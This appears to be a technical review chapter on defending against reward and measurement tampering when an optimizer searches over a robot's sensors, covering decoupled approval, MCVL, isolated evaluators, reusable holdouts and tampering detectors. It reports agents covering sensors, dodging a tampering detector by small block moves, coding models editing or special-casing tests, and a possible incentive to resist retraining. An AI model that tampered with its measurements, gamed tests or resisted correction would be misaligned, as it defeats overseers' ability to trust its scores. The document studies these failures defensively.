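
Bill Hibbard, in *Model-based Utility Functions*, starts from his dogs. They are out of sight and he can't hear them, so he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he is content because of that belief. Watching a film fills his eyes with false images without changing what he thinks about the dogs. Hibbard's agent likewise learns a model, q, of its environment from its history, h. The model gives a probability to each possible hidden situation, z, and the agent's utility is an average over those situations:

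u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z)

Suppose the bench robot believes that the bin holds three diamonds and two rocks, for a score of one. It then tapes a photograph of five diamonds over its lens. A reward computed from the latest image jumps to five. A belief-based reward depends on how the robot updates:

P(bin | image, tape) ∝ P(image | bin, tape) · P(bin)

The robot's model accounts for the tape because it takes in the robot's actions as well as its observations. With the photograph in place, the image shows five diamonds whatever the bin contains, so the first factor on the right is the same for all possible contents. The belief therefore does not change, and the reward stays at one. The robot can also no longer see the stones it still has to sort, so it should expect to do worse from then on.

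Hibbard shows that this works in two toy worlds. In one, the agent earns 1 whenever it correctly predicts an on/off variable, which takes a new random value every fourth step. An agent that watches the variable is right on three steps out of four and guesses on the other, so it averages 0.875. An agent that overwrites its own observations averages 0.5, which gives the agent a reason to leave them alone. Hibbard acknowledges that two examples are not a general proof. In a fully predictable world, an agent with an accurate model no longer needs its observations, so it loses this reason not to tamper with them.

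Everitt and colleagues give a more general analysis that accounts for changes in the agent's model as it learns. They find (Claim 9) that an agent has no instrumental goal to influence its future model if it plans as though its current model will guide all its later choices. This result assumes a fixed reward function and a model that affects the world only through the agent's actions. An agent that anticipates changes to its model may have an incentive to prevent them (Claim 8), which could mean resisting further training.

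It may have reason to because the numbers inside a model have no fixed meaning. One model might represent 90% confidence in the first of two situations as (0.9, 0.1), and a retrained one might represent the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that still used the old interpretation would then encourage the opposite behaviour.

The main objection to this design is that the reward function has to interpret the agent's beliefs correctly. If it misinterprets some of them, the agent can gain by getting into those belief states. Everitt and colleagues reply that an agent with no incentive to tamper with its model keeps a stable relationship between the world and its beliefs, so the beliefs are interpretable "at least in principle". Most of the work of interpreting a large neural network's beliefs would still remain to be done.

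The beliefs also have to contain the relevant facts. A model trained to predict future observations needs to track the diamonds only if some future observation could reveal them. In the diamond grid, the agent can clear the fakes from its view, so the real diamonds still matter for prediction. If the photograph on the lens were permanent, a model could predict just as well without tracking the diamonds.

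### Training the model and the sensor together

Belief-based rewards need a model that the agent fits to its past. Hibbard points out that an agent can't judge a more accurate model by looking forward through its existing one. Let θ be the model's parameters. The safe rule and the dangerous one are

θ = argmax P(history | θ) · P(θ)

θ = argmax E[ reward(beliefs under θ) ]

The dangerous rule selects a model that is always certain the bin is full of diamonds. The robot then needs no photograph.

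Co-design can switch from one rule to the other without anybody intending it. In the three-sensor example, suppose the evaluator scores the robot's beliefs. If an engineer has calibrated each sensor on stones of known type, a robot with sensor A is 80% sure that a stone that looks like a diamond is one. It expects 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points for binning such a stone, and half of all stones look like diamonds, so it reports 0.30 points per stone. It reports 0.45 with sensor B and 0 with sensor C, and all three figures equal the true scores.

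Now suppose the model learns only from the readings of whichever sensor the search is testing. C never shows a rock, so "every stone is a diamond" fits the model's data. If the models for A and B also treat their readings as accurate, the scores are the same as when the evaluator read the robot's own sensor, and the outer loop again picks C. This calculation is an inference from the published analyses, neither of which includes a search over sensors. It suggests that belief-based rewards are safe in co-design only if the calibration data come from a source the search can't influence.

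### Asking about an action the agent did not take

In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, a supervisor rates how good an action would be in the current state, including its long-term consequences, so the agent only has to maximize the approval of its next action. This method does not require anyone to read the agent's beliefs.

At each step, the program draws two actions independently from the same policy. The agent executes one of them, a, and the supervisor rates the other, k. The executed action may corrupt the rating on its way back. If δ(s, k) is the true approval, c is the corruption and α is the step size, the update is

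θ ← θ + α · (δ(s, k) + c) · ∇_θ log π(k | s)

This has the same form as the REINFORCE rule that trained the digit-reading network where to look. The corruption depends on a, which the program drew independently of k, so its average effect on the update is

E[c] · E[∇_θ log π(k | s)] = E[c] · 0 = 0

The second factor is zero because the action probabilities must sum to 1, so a uniform bonus can't raise them all.

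Suppose the robot sorts a stone half the time (true approval 1) and tapes a picture over the supervisor's camera the other half (true approval 0), and the picture adds 10 to any rating given while it is up. Ordinary training credits sorting with 1 and taping with 10. With decoupling, the picture is up for half of the ratings of each action, so sorting averages 1 + 5 = 6 and taping averages 0 + 5 = 5, which preserves the one-point difference in true approval.

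The researchers tested the method on the apple-collecting task in REALab, where movable blocks carry the feedback to the agent. They counted an episode as tampering if the agent's reading was ever off by more than 10.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
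| Approval of the executed action, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the executed action, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary learning from rewards the blocks can't affect | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row had nothing to gain from moving blocks, so its 6% tampering rate is probably accidental. The policy-gradient version of decoupled approval matched that rate. Most of the improvement came from switching to approval with no planning ahead, which cut tampering from 78% to 18%, and the rest came from decoupling. Each figure is an average of only two training runs. The approval came from a network trained on the true rewards, so the supervisor was far better informed than a person would be.

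Metoyer's agents stopped misusing their reset when each press carried a large enough penalty, but in that case the program could detect every press. In REALab, the detector caught all of an ordinary agent's tampering episodes, none of which it had trained on. But an agent trained against the detector learned to shift the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered without setting it off in 46% of episodes.

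The proof assumes that corruption adds the same amount to the rating of every action. The researchers consider this assumption too strong for many real settings, apparently including REALab. It fails for what they call self-aggrandizing actions. If the robot holds up a sign praising the taping of pictures, the sign may raise only the ratings for taping, in which case the bias no longer cancels. If tampering replaces every rating with the same number, the agent learns nothing. A supervisor also has to judge actions whose results nobody will see.

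Later work shows that the results depend heavily on how approval is given. *MONA* also combines approval with a short horizon, without the separate query. Under its incentive analysis, the agent still has a motive to manipulate the current rating, for example by making a rater think that an action will turn out well. Its experiments also showed that multi-step cheating can return when approval depends on actual outcomes. Heath replaced MONA's exact approval with learned classifiers. The best version never cheated in the camera-blocking task, but it completed the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% for exact approval. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so the agent may simply have learned very little.

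### Filtering what the agent learns from

Modification-Considering Value Learning (MCVL), published by Opryshko and colleagues in June 2026, leaves the reward as it is and filters the agent's training data. It works with learners that store experiences, each consisting of a situation, an action, the reward and the next situation, and train on samples of them. MCVL also trains a model, R̂, to predict rewards, and uses the learner's own estimate of long-term value, Q.

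An experience whose reward is close to R̂'s prediction goes straight into the memory. Otherwise, the program makes two copies of the agent and trains both for the same number of steps, 5,000 in the standard gridworld settings. Only one copy trains on the new experience. The program then runs both copies from the same starting points and scores each run:

Ĝ = R̂(s₀, a₀) + γ R̂(s₁, a₁) + … + γⁿ⁻¹ R̂(sₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁) + γⁿ Q(sₙ, aₙ)

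R̂ and Q stay frozen during this comparison. If the copy with the new experience scores lower, the program discards the experience and restarts the episode.

One test world shows why MCVL can work. The agent should push a box upwards, but a cell at the bottom gives a spurious reward of 5, and collecting it repeatedly pushes the box down. The copy that trains on this bonus learns to keep collecting it. The frozen reward model was not trained on the bonus, so it gives that copy a low score for moving the box down. When Opryshko and colleagues moved the bonus where it did not conflict with the task, MCVL accepted it.

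They also prove that if the score Ĝ is always within ε of the true expected return, accepting an experience can't make the forecast policy worse than the alternative by more than 2ε, and MCVL never rejects an improvement larger than 2ε. The factor of two covers the worst case, in which one copy's score is ε too high and the other's is ε too low. The bound applies to each decision separately, so small losses can still add up over many accepted experiences.

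Opryshko and colleagues ran ten agents in each of four gridworlds and three simulated robot tasks, including the two with sensor faults. In all seven, MCVL ended up performing about as well as an agent trained on the true reward, while the ordinary learners exploited the flaws. MCVL took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long to train on the robot tasks.

The filter accounts for only part of these good results. MCVL first needs some experience that contains no cheating, which in the gridworlds came from versions without the exploit. In the box world, where the researchers varied the amount of this experience, MCVL with none of it did no better than the ordinary learner. A much simpler method, which freezes the reward model after this early training and doesn't filter experience, matched the agent trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. The filter helped most clearly in a world where an agent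 should avoid a forbidden shortcut even when no supervisor is present.

The test closest to observation tampering was a gridworld in which the agent waters tomatoes and can enter a bucket that makes every tomato look watered. MCVL prevented the cheating only when the researchers scored the two copies with a simulator that tracked the tomatoes' true state. They compare this to a person in virtual reality who still knows where their body is. Somebody would have to give a robot on a real bench the same knowledge of its actual surroundings.

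### When an outer loop also chooses the sensors

None of the proofs and arguments behind these designs covers a search over sensors, so we can only infer what they imply for co-design. Claim 7 is the easiest to extend. If choosing a sensor counts as the agent's first action, a reward can require the right sensor followed by the right actions. But the designer would have to know the right sensor in advance, which would make the search unnecessary.

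Claim 9 concerns what an agent can gain through its actions, so it does not apply to an outer loop, which can raise the score by choosing a sensor that gives the model overly favorable beliefs. The calibrated sensors above show that the ranking can still be correct, but because of the calibration, not Claim 9.

For decoupled approval, the proof still covers the inner loop with any one sensor, as long as the corruption stays uniform. It does not cover comparisons between sensors. If the outer loop ranks designs by the approval they report, then

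J(φ) = E[δ] + E[c_φ]

and the corruption no longer cancels. A camera that adds 10 to every rating beats an honest one, even if the robots using them learn to sort equally well.

An outer loop can also undo the short horizon that approval methods depend on. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested learners in a game where a selfish move gains half a point now but loses a full point in the next round. The learners ignored all future reward, so they should have made the selfish move, and without an outer loop they did. The researchers then added population-based training, an outer loop that trains many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst with copies of the best. In large populations, the learners often gave up the immediate half point for the later gain, although the reward had not changed. Rotating learners between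 separate copies of the game mostly removed the effect, but did not work well in a simulated news recommender. The study did not involve sensors, but it is direct evidence that outer-loop selection can restore an incentive that the inner loop's design had hidden.

MCVL's bound holds for any sensor, but ε can become so large that the bound is useless. If a sensor never shows rocks, the early training data contain none either, so the predicted and observed rewards agree and the filter accepts everything without running a check. Detection can also become less consistent when only the view changes, as Opryshko and colleagues found when they increased the number of supervisors in the picture from one to ten. A designer could instead apply the filter to the sensors themselves, accepting a new one only if the forecast score does not fall. But the frozen estimator would then have to score robots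 with different sensors accurately, and a designer with such an estimator could use it as the outer loop's score from the start.

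## Keeping the evaluator's measurements outside the search

No reward design so far reliably protects a search over sensors, so engineers on a co-design project also have to protect the measurement the score is based on. They do much of this before the search starts, when they decide what the optimizer can edit, read or physically affect.

### Closing the routes to the score

*ConfGuard* (2026) describes a monitor that checks the decisions of language-model agents that manage machine maintenance. The monitor must be out of an attacker's reach "or it protects nothing", so its settings are on a separate control system, outside the software container where the agent runs. On the sorting bench, the same rule would cover the overhead camera, the program that counts the stones and the file that stores the scores. The separation has to be complete, because an agent with its own camera no longer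 has a reason to keep the evaluator's view clear.

| Route | How it could raise the bench robot's score | What to do before the search |
|---|---|---|
| Shared sensor | The search tilts the camera until the rocks leave the frame | Score with a camera whose settings the search can't change |
| Shared preprocessing | Both cameras use one image filter, and the search tunes it until pale rocks disappear | Give the evaluator its own fixed copy of the software |
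| Writable log | The robot's program edits the file of stone counts | Keep the file on a machine the robot can't write to |
| Electrical or timing leakage | The arm's motors disturb the overhead camera's power supply, and it drops frames | Use separate power, and run the arm over an unchanging bin to see whether the count moves |
| Evaluation cues | A light comes on when the evaluator takes a picture, and the robot covers the rocks just then | Take pictures at random times with no visible signal |

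Leakage is easy to miss. Layzell's evolved gate depended on the oscilloscope he had attached only to observe it. In software, leakage can also occur through timing. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) cites a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, of models that altered a time function to trick the scoring program. *Physical AI* (2026) recommends testing the whole path from input to action, because a model can work correctly on measurements that someone has already falsified.

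Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, measured how much damage can result when a safety check shares data with the agent it checks. In a simulated power grid with 26 solar installations, an agent asks to feed in more solar power, and an automatic gate approves the request if it predicts that voltages will stay within limits. Such gates usually use the same estimate of the grid as the agent. An attacker who falsified the solar installations' reports got 95% of unsafe requests past this kind of gate, even though the gate also ran standard tests for bad data. Those tests look for contradictory readings, and the grid had few other measurements to contradict the false reports.

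A gate that also read voltage meters outside the attacker's control approved only 3.1% of the unsafe requests. It rejected 22% of the safe ones, all of them within 1% of the limit. The attacker in this study knew the grid model and chose the false data deliberately, which makes it harder to defend against than most design searches.

### The score is itself a signal

Even an evaluator that nothing can tamper with passes information to the search, because the search needs feedback on which designs did well. If 120 designs compete and the search receives only the identity of the winner, it gets at most log₂ 120, or about 6.9 bits. Repeated selection can pass on much more. The simulation that evolved eyes scored 16 designs per generation, and a complete ranking of 16 designs carries up to log₂(16!), or about 44 bits. Over 100 generations, that could total about 4,400 bits.

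Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, prove a result that gives these bits a practical meaning. Suppose that any one fixed design has a probability of at most p of getting a misleading score on a particular test set. If the search has received k bits about that test set, the design it proposes next gets a misleading score with probability at most

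2ᵏ · p

This is because k bits can lead the search to at most 2ᵏ different proposals, and each adds at most p to the risk.

If one fixed design is tested on 1,000 stones, a standard bound says the probability that its measured accuracy is at least five percentage points too high is at most e⁻⁵, or about 0.7%. For the winner among 120 designs, the bound rises to 81%, which is almost no guarantee. With 2,000 stones, it falls to 0.5%. Each further bit requires about 139 more stones to keep the same bound, so 4,400 bits would require more than 600,000. These are worst-case figures, and a real search probably uses few of its bits to fit the quirks of a test set.

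The bound covers only chance errors. Sensor C, which shows every stone as a diamond, wins when the evaluator reads the robot's own sensor, and picking it out of three options takes just 1.6 bits. It would win again on new stones, so limiting the bits can't replace isolating the evaluator.

### Reusing a test set

The simplest protection against chance errors is a fresh test set for every round of selection, but somebody has to collect and label it. Dwork and colleagues offer a cheaper method, the reusable holdout. A designer splits the labelled examples into a training set, open to any use, and a holdout, which only a program called Thresholdout can read. For each design, the program compares the average scores on the two sets:

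- If they differ by less than a threshold plus some random noise, it returns the training score.
- If they differ by more, it returns the holdout score with noise added and takes one unit from a budget, b.

The program stops answering when the budget runs out. If a design does equally well on both sets, the designer learns only that the two scores agree, which reveals almost nothing about the holdout.

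Dwork and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, every answer is within τ of the true average until the designer has used up the budget. For m questions, the holdout needs a number of examples of the order of

(ln(m/δ) / τ²) · min( b, √(b · ln(ln(m/δ)/τ)) )

Because m appears only inside logarithms, a designer can ask a huge number of questions as long as few of them overfit.

Dwork and colleagues gave each example 10,000 random attributes and assigned its label by coin toss, so no classifier could be right more than half the time. An analyst who used an ordinary holdout both to choose 500 attributes and to test the result would have reported an accuracy of over 63%. With Thresholdout, the reported accuracy stayed close to the true 50%. When 20 of the attributes carried a weak signal, an analyst using Thresholdout could still find a good classifier.

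The experiment used looser settings than the proof requires. With the proof's constants, answering 120 questions with a tolerance of 0.05 and 95% confidence would require about 5.6 million holdout examples for a budget of one. Dwork and colleagues did not intend those constants for direct use, so support for the method in practice comes more from the experiment than from the theorem.

The guarantee also assumes that the examples come independently from one distribution. Two sensors record the same stone differently, so a bench laboratory designing sensors would have to hold out the stones themselves, rather than pictures of them, and record them again with each new design.

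Dwork and colleagues also analyse a checker that answers only pass or fail. If it stops after five failures, its answers to 1,000 questions carry at most about 50 bits of information, because at most five of them can be failures. This would suit a protected final evaluator that only approves or rejects designs that did well elsewhere.

### Several instruments and their disagreements

A distorted measurement is easier to notice beside others that the optimizer has not distorted in the same way. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four text datasets to study this. One consists of short programs in which a protector and a robber act on a vault that starts with a diamond. Three checks measure the greatest shine in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the vault's printed description contains the word "Diamond". In one example,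 the robber takes the diamond, but all three checks still indicate that it is there, because a rock of equal hardness stays behind and the protector has overwritten the shine and description checks.

Another dataset contains stories about an AI with a profit target and an auditor who visits the bank's website, phones the bank and studies the transactions. The other two datasets use edited texts and programs with test cases. Each dataset has a small trusted set with only examples whose measurements match the truth. The other examples have no true labels, and a detector has to separate real successes from faked ones even though every measurement is positive in both.

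Roger and colleagues argue that this needs more than one bit of measurement. Suppose a tampering attempt fools each of three independent instruments with probability 0.9. It fools all three 73% of the time, and in 27% of attempts their readings conflict. With a single yes-or-no instrument, a failed attempt produces a "no", which looks the same as an honest failure. One instrument can be enough if its output is detailed enough to reveal tampering, as when a video looks faked.

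In one of their methods, they train a language model to predict the measurements, then train a small classifier on the model's internal activity to separate cases where the measurements disagree from cases where they match. They hope that successful tampering produces internal activity similar to that of failed attempts.

Roger and colleagues score a detector by the probability that it rates a random real success above a random faked one (AUROC), so guessing scores 0.5. Four methods beat the simple baselines on the diamonds, though the paper gives conflicting accounts of how close they came to a detector trained on the true labels. The disagreement method did best on the stories but was far from perfect, and it gave a smaller improvement on the edited texts. No method beat the simplest baselines on the programs. An accidental bug can also make a program pass some tests and fail others, so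 disagreement among the tests is weak evidence of tampering. None of the datasets came from a system that was trying to evade the detectors.

Later work has made uneven progress. EleutherAI's *mad research update* describes a related test, in which language models answer correctly when a prompt begins with "Alice" and follow a faulty rule when it begins with "Bob". A simple detector averaged 0.95 at telling the two cases apart. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, suspected that the detector was partly recognizing the names. When they used 16 names of each kind, detection became harder on most datasets. Their best detector, which also learned from unlabelled test examples, averaged 0.94 on one model and 0.79 on another. No detector worked across all models and tasks.

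*The Deception Problem* reports that when researchers at FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, trained models against a lie detector, the models stayed honest if the training kept them close to an honest starting model and heavily penalized detected lies. This is encouraging, but lies in text are very different from camera positions that hide rocks, so the result may not carry over.

Another approach is to plant opportunities to cheat. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) adds traps to 89 coding environments, so a program can record whether an agent used one. This avoids the need for a classifier, but it detects only the planted exploits.

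How an evaluator uses an independent reading also matters. Xia compared two gates that read the same four voltage meters and rejected safe requests equally often. One merged the readings into the shared estimate of the grid and approved 32% of unsafe requests. The other added the predicted rise in voltage directly to each reading, compared the result with the limit, and approved 8%. When the attacker adapted to each gate, these figures rose to 78% for the first and 20% for the second. Merging let the false reports outweigh the good readings. For the sorting bench, this suggests checking the second camera's count separately before averaging it with the first camera's.

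Xia also suggests a small trial. Before approving a request, the gate can apply a quarter or half of it and compare the change in voltage with the prediction. A bench laboratory could drop a known rock into the bin and check that the score falls by one.

None of this helps much if the instruments fail together. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) proposes a consistency check for computer networks and warns that "correlated sensors may agree and still be wrong". In the sorting example, sensor A scored above the better sensor, B, because the camera shared A's mistakes. Two cameras of different types, at different angles, are therefore more useful than two copies of the same one.

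### Testing the finalists under new conditions

A design that depends on one instrument should score worse when measured with another. But all three sensors score lower when the evaluator switches from the robot's own sensor to a separate camera, so a drop alone is weak evidence of that dependence. The stronger evidence is that the ranking changes and C, the apparent winner, loses its entire score.

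Tests in other rooms, with other parts and with other random seeds check for different dependencies. The room matters because the optimizer can use anything that stays constant during the search. Bird and Layzell compare their circuits to organisms that specialize in stable surroundings, and note that general solutions appear only where conditions vary. Varying the lighting, power supply and instruments during the search should therefore help more than a single test at the end, although it makes each evaluation slower. The best candidates also need retraining with new seeds, since Metoyer's lost much of their lead when retrained.

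Removing channels one at a time shows what a design relies on. Unplugging an irrelevant channel should not change the score, and covering the robot's only camera should lower it sharply. If the score stays the same with the camera covered, the evaluator is probably measuring something other than sorting. Analysts studied Thompson's tone detector in a similar way, by fixing parts of the chip at a constant output. Fixing some parts made the output less reliable even though they had no connection to the rest of the circuit, so testing only the parts on the wiring diagram would have missed them.

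The last check is an audit, in which a person determines the true outcome for a random sample of results. If 60 audited results contain no false successes, the true rate of false successes is below 5% with 95% confidence. An audit can work with a much smaller sample when it is used to veto designs than when it is part of an average score. For example, half the stones that C puts in the bin are rocks, compared with 5% for B. A rule that rejects any design with more than two rocks in a sample of ten would reject C about 95% of the time and B about 1% of the time.

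Software projects can use hidden tests as a kind of audit. *SpecBench* (2026) gives coding agents 30 large tasks, such as writing a database, with visible tests for individual features. Hidden tests then combine the features, and the benchmark reports the difference:

Δ = visible score − hidden score

A large Δ is a reason to look closer, but *Countdown-Code* (2026) points out that passing the visible tests and failing the hidden ones is not proof of gaming. Combined features are harder to get right, so a gap can appear without gaming.

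Somebody then has to review what the agent did. AI reviewers can help, but Zhong and colleagues found that such reviewers caught 86% to 89% of cheating on simple programming tasks and only 42% to 65% on larger ones. NIST, the US standards agency, found that reviewer models were significantly more reliable when given the intended solution. For a sensor search, the equivalent would be a short statement of how a good design should achieve its score.

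### How much to hide from the optimizer

An optimizer can't fit itself to tests it never sees, but it also can't learn from them. Zhong and colleagues measured both effects with programming tasks whose tests they had changed to contradict the written instructions. They told the models to follow the instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating. GPT-5, a leading model in 2025, passed 54% of the tasks in one set.

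Hiding the tests cut cheating almost to zero, but the models also did worse on the original, solvable tasks. Giving them read-only access to the tests restored their performance on those tasks and stopped the most direct form of cheating, which was editing them. Models still cheated in subtler ways. Some wrote code that recognized particular tests, and others returned an object programmed to equal any answer.

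Letting models see which tests had failed and try again involved a similar trade-off. Their pass rate on solvable tasks rose from 80% to 83%, but their cheating rate on impossible ones also rose, from 33% to 38%. For some models, an option to stop and ask for a human worked better than secrecy. It lowered GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% with little harm to honest work, though it had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. These models are more than a year old, so the exact rates are a poor guide to how current ones behave.

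Secrecy also fails if the agent can damage the evaluator's input without knowing how the evaluator works. The self-editing agent that removed the markers from its log could not see the checking code while it edited itself. There is also some evidence for openness. When Xia let language-model agents consult the independent gate as a tool, they did so in 93% to 100% of episodes. Making the check compulsory did not reduce violations further, and the remaining errors came from the gate itself.

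A sensor project can reasonably disclose its scoring rule while keeping secret which stones, rooms and cameras will decide the final test. To make progress, the search needs the rule, which rewards diamonds and penalizes rocks, and detailed scores from a development evaluator. It doesn't need the details of the final test. The final evaluator can then report only pass or fail, which keeps the number of bits it reveals small.

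### What sensor designers have tried

The eye, light-sensor and photoreceptor studies isolated the evaluator by scoring from the simulator's true state. None of them ran the same search with an exposed evaluator for comparison, so they can't show how much distortion the isolation prevented.

Yan and colleagues came closest to a direct test, because their two measures ranked the same pair of cameras differently under heavy noise. Atanov and colleagues tested under changed conditions with a trial on a real robot, but they used only one robot. Experimenters have swapped chips and transistors in evolved circuits, but mostly to find out how a finished circuit worked.

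Nobody appears to have tried the other four safeguards on a search over sensors. Dwork and colleagues tested the reusable holdout on artificial classification data, and the tampering detectors have worked only on text and code. Xia's independent meters protected individual decisions in a simulated grid, and the evidence on hidden tests comes from coding agents.
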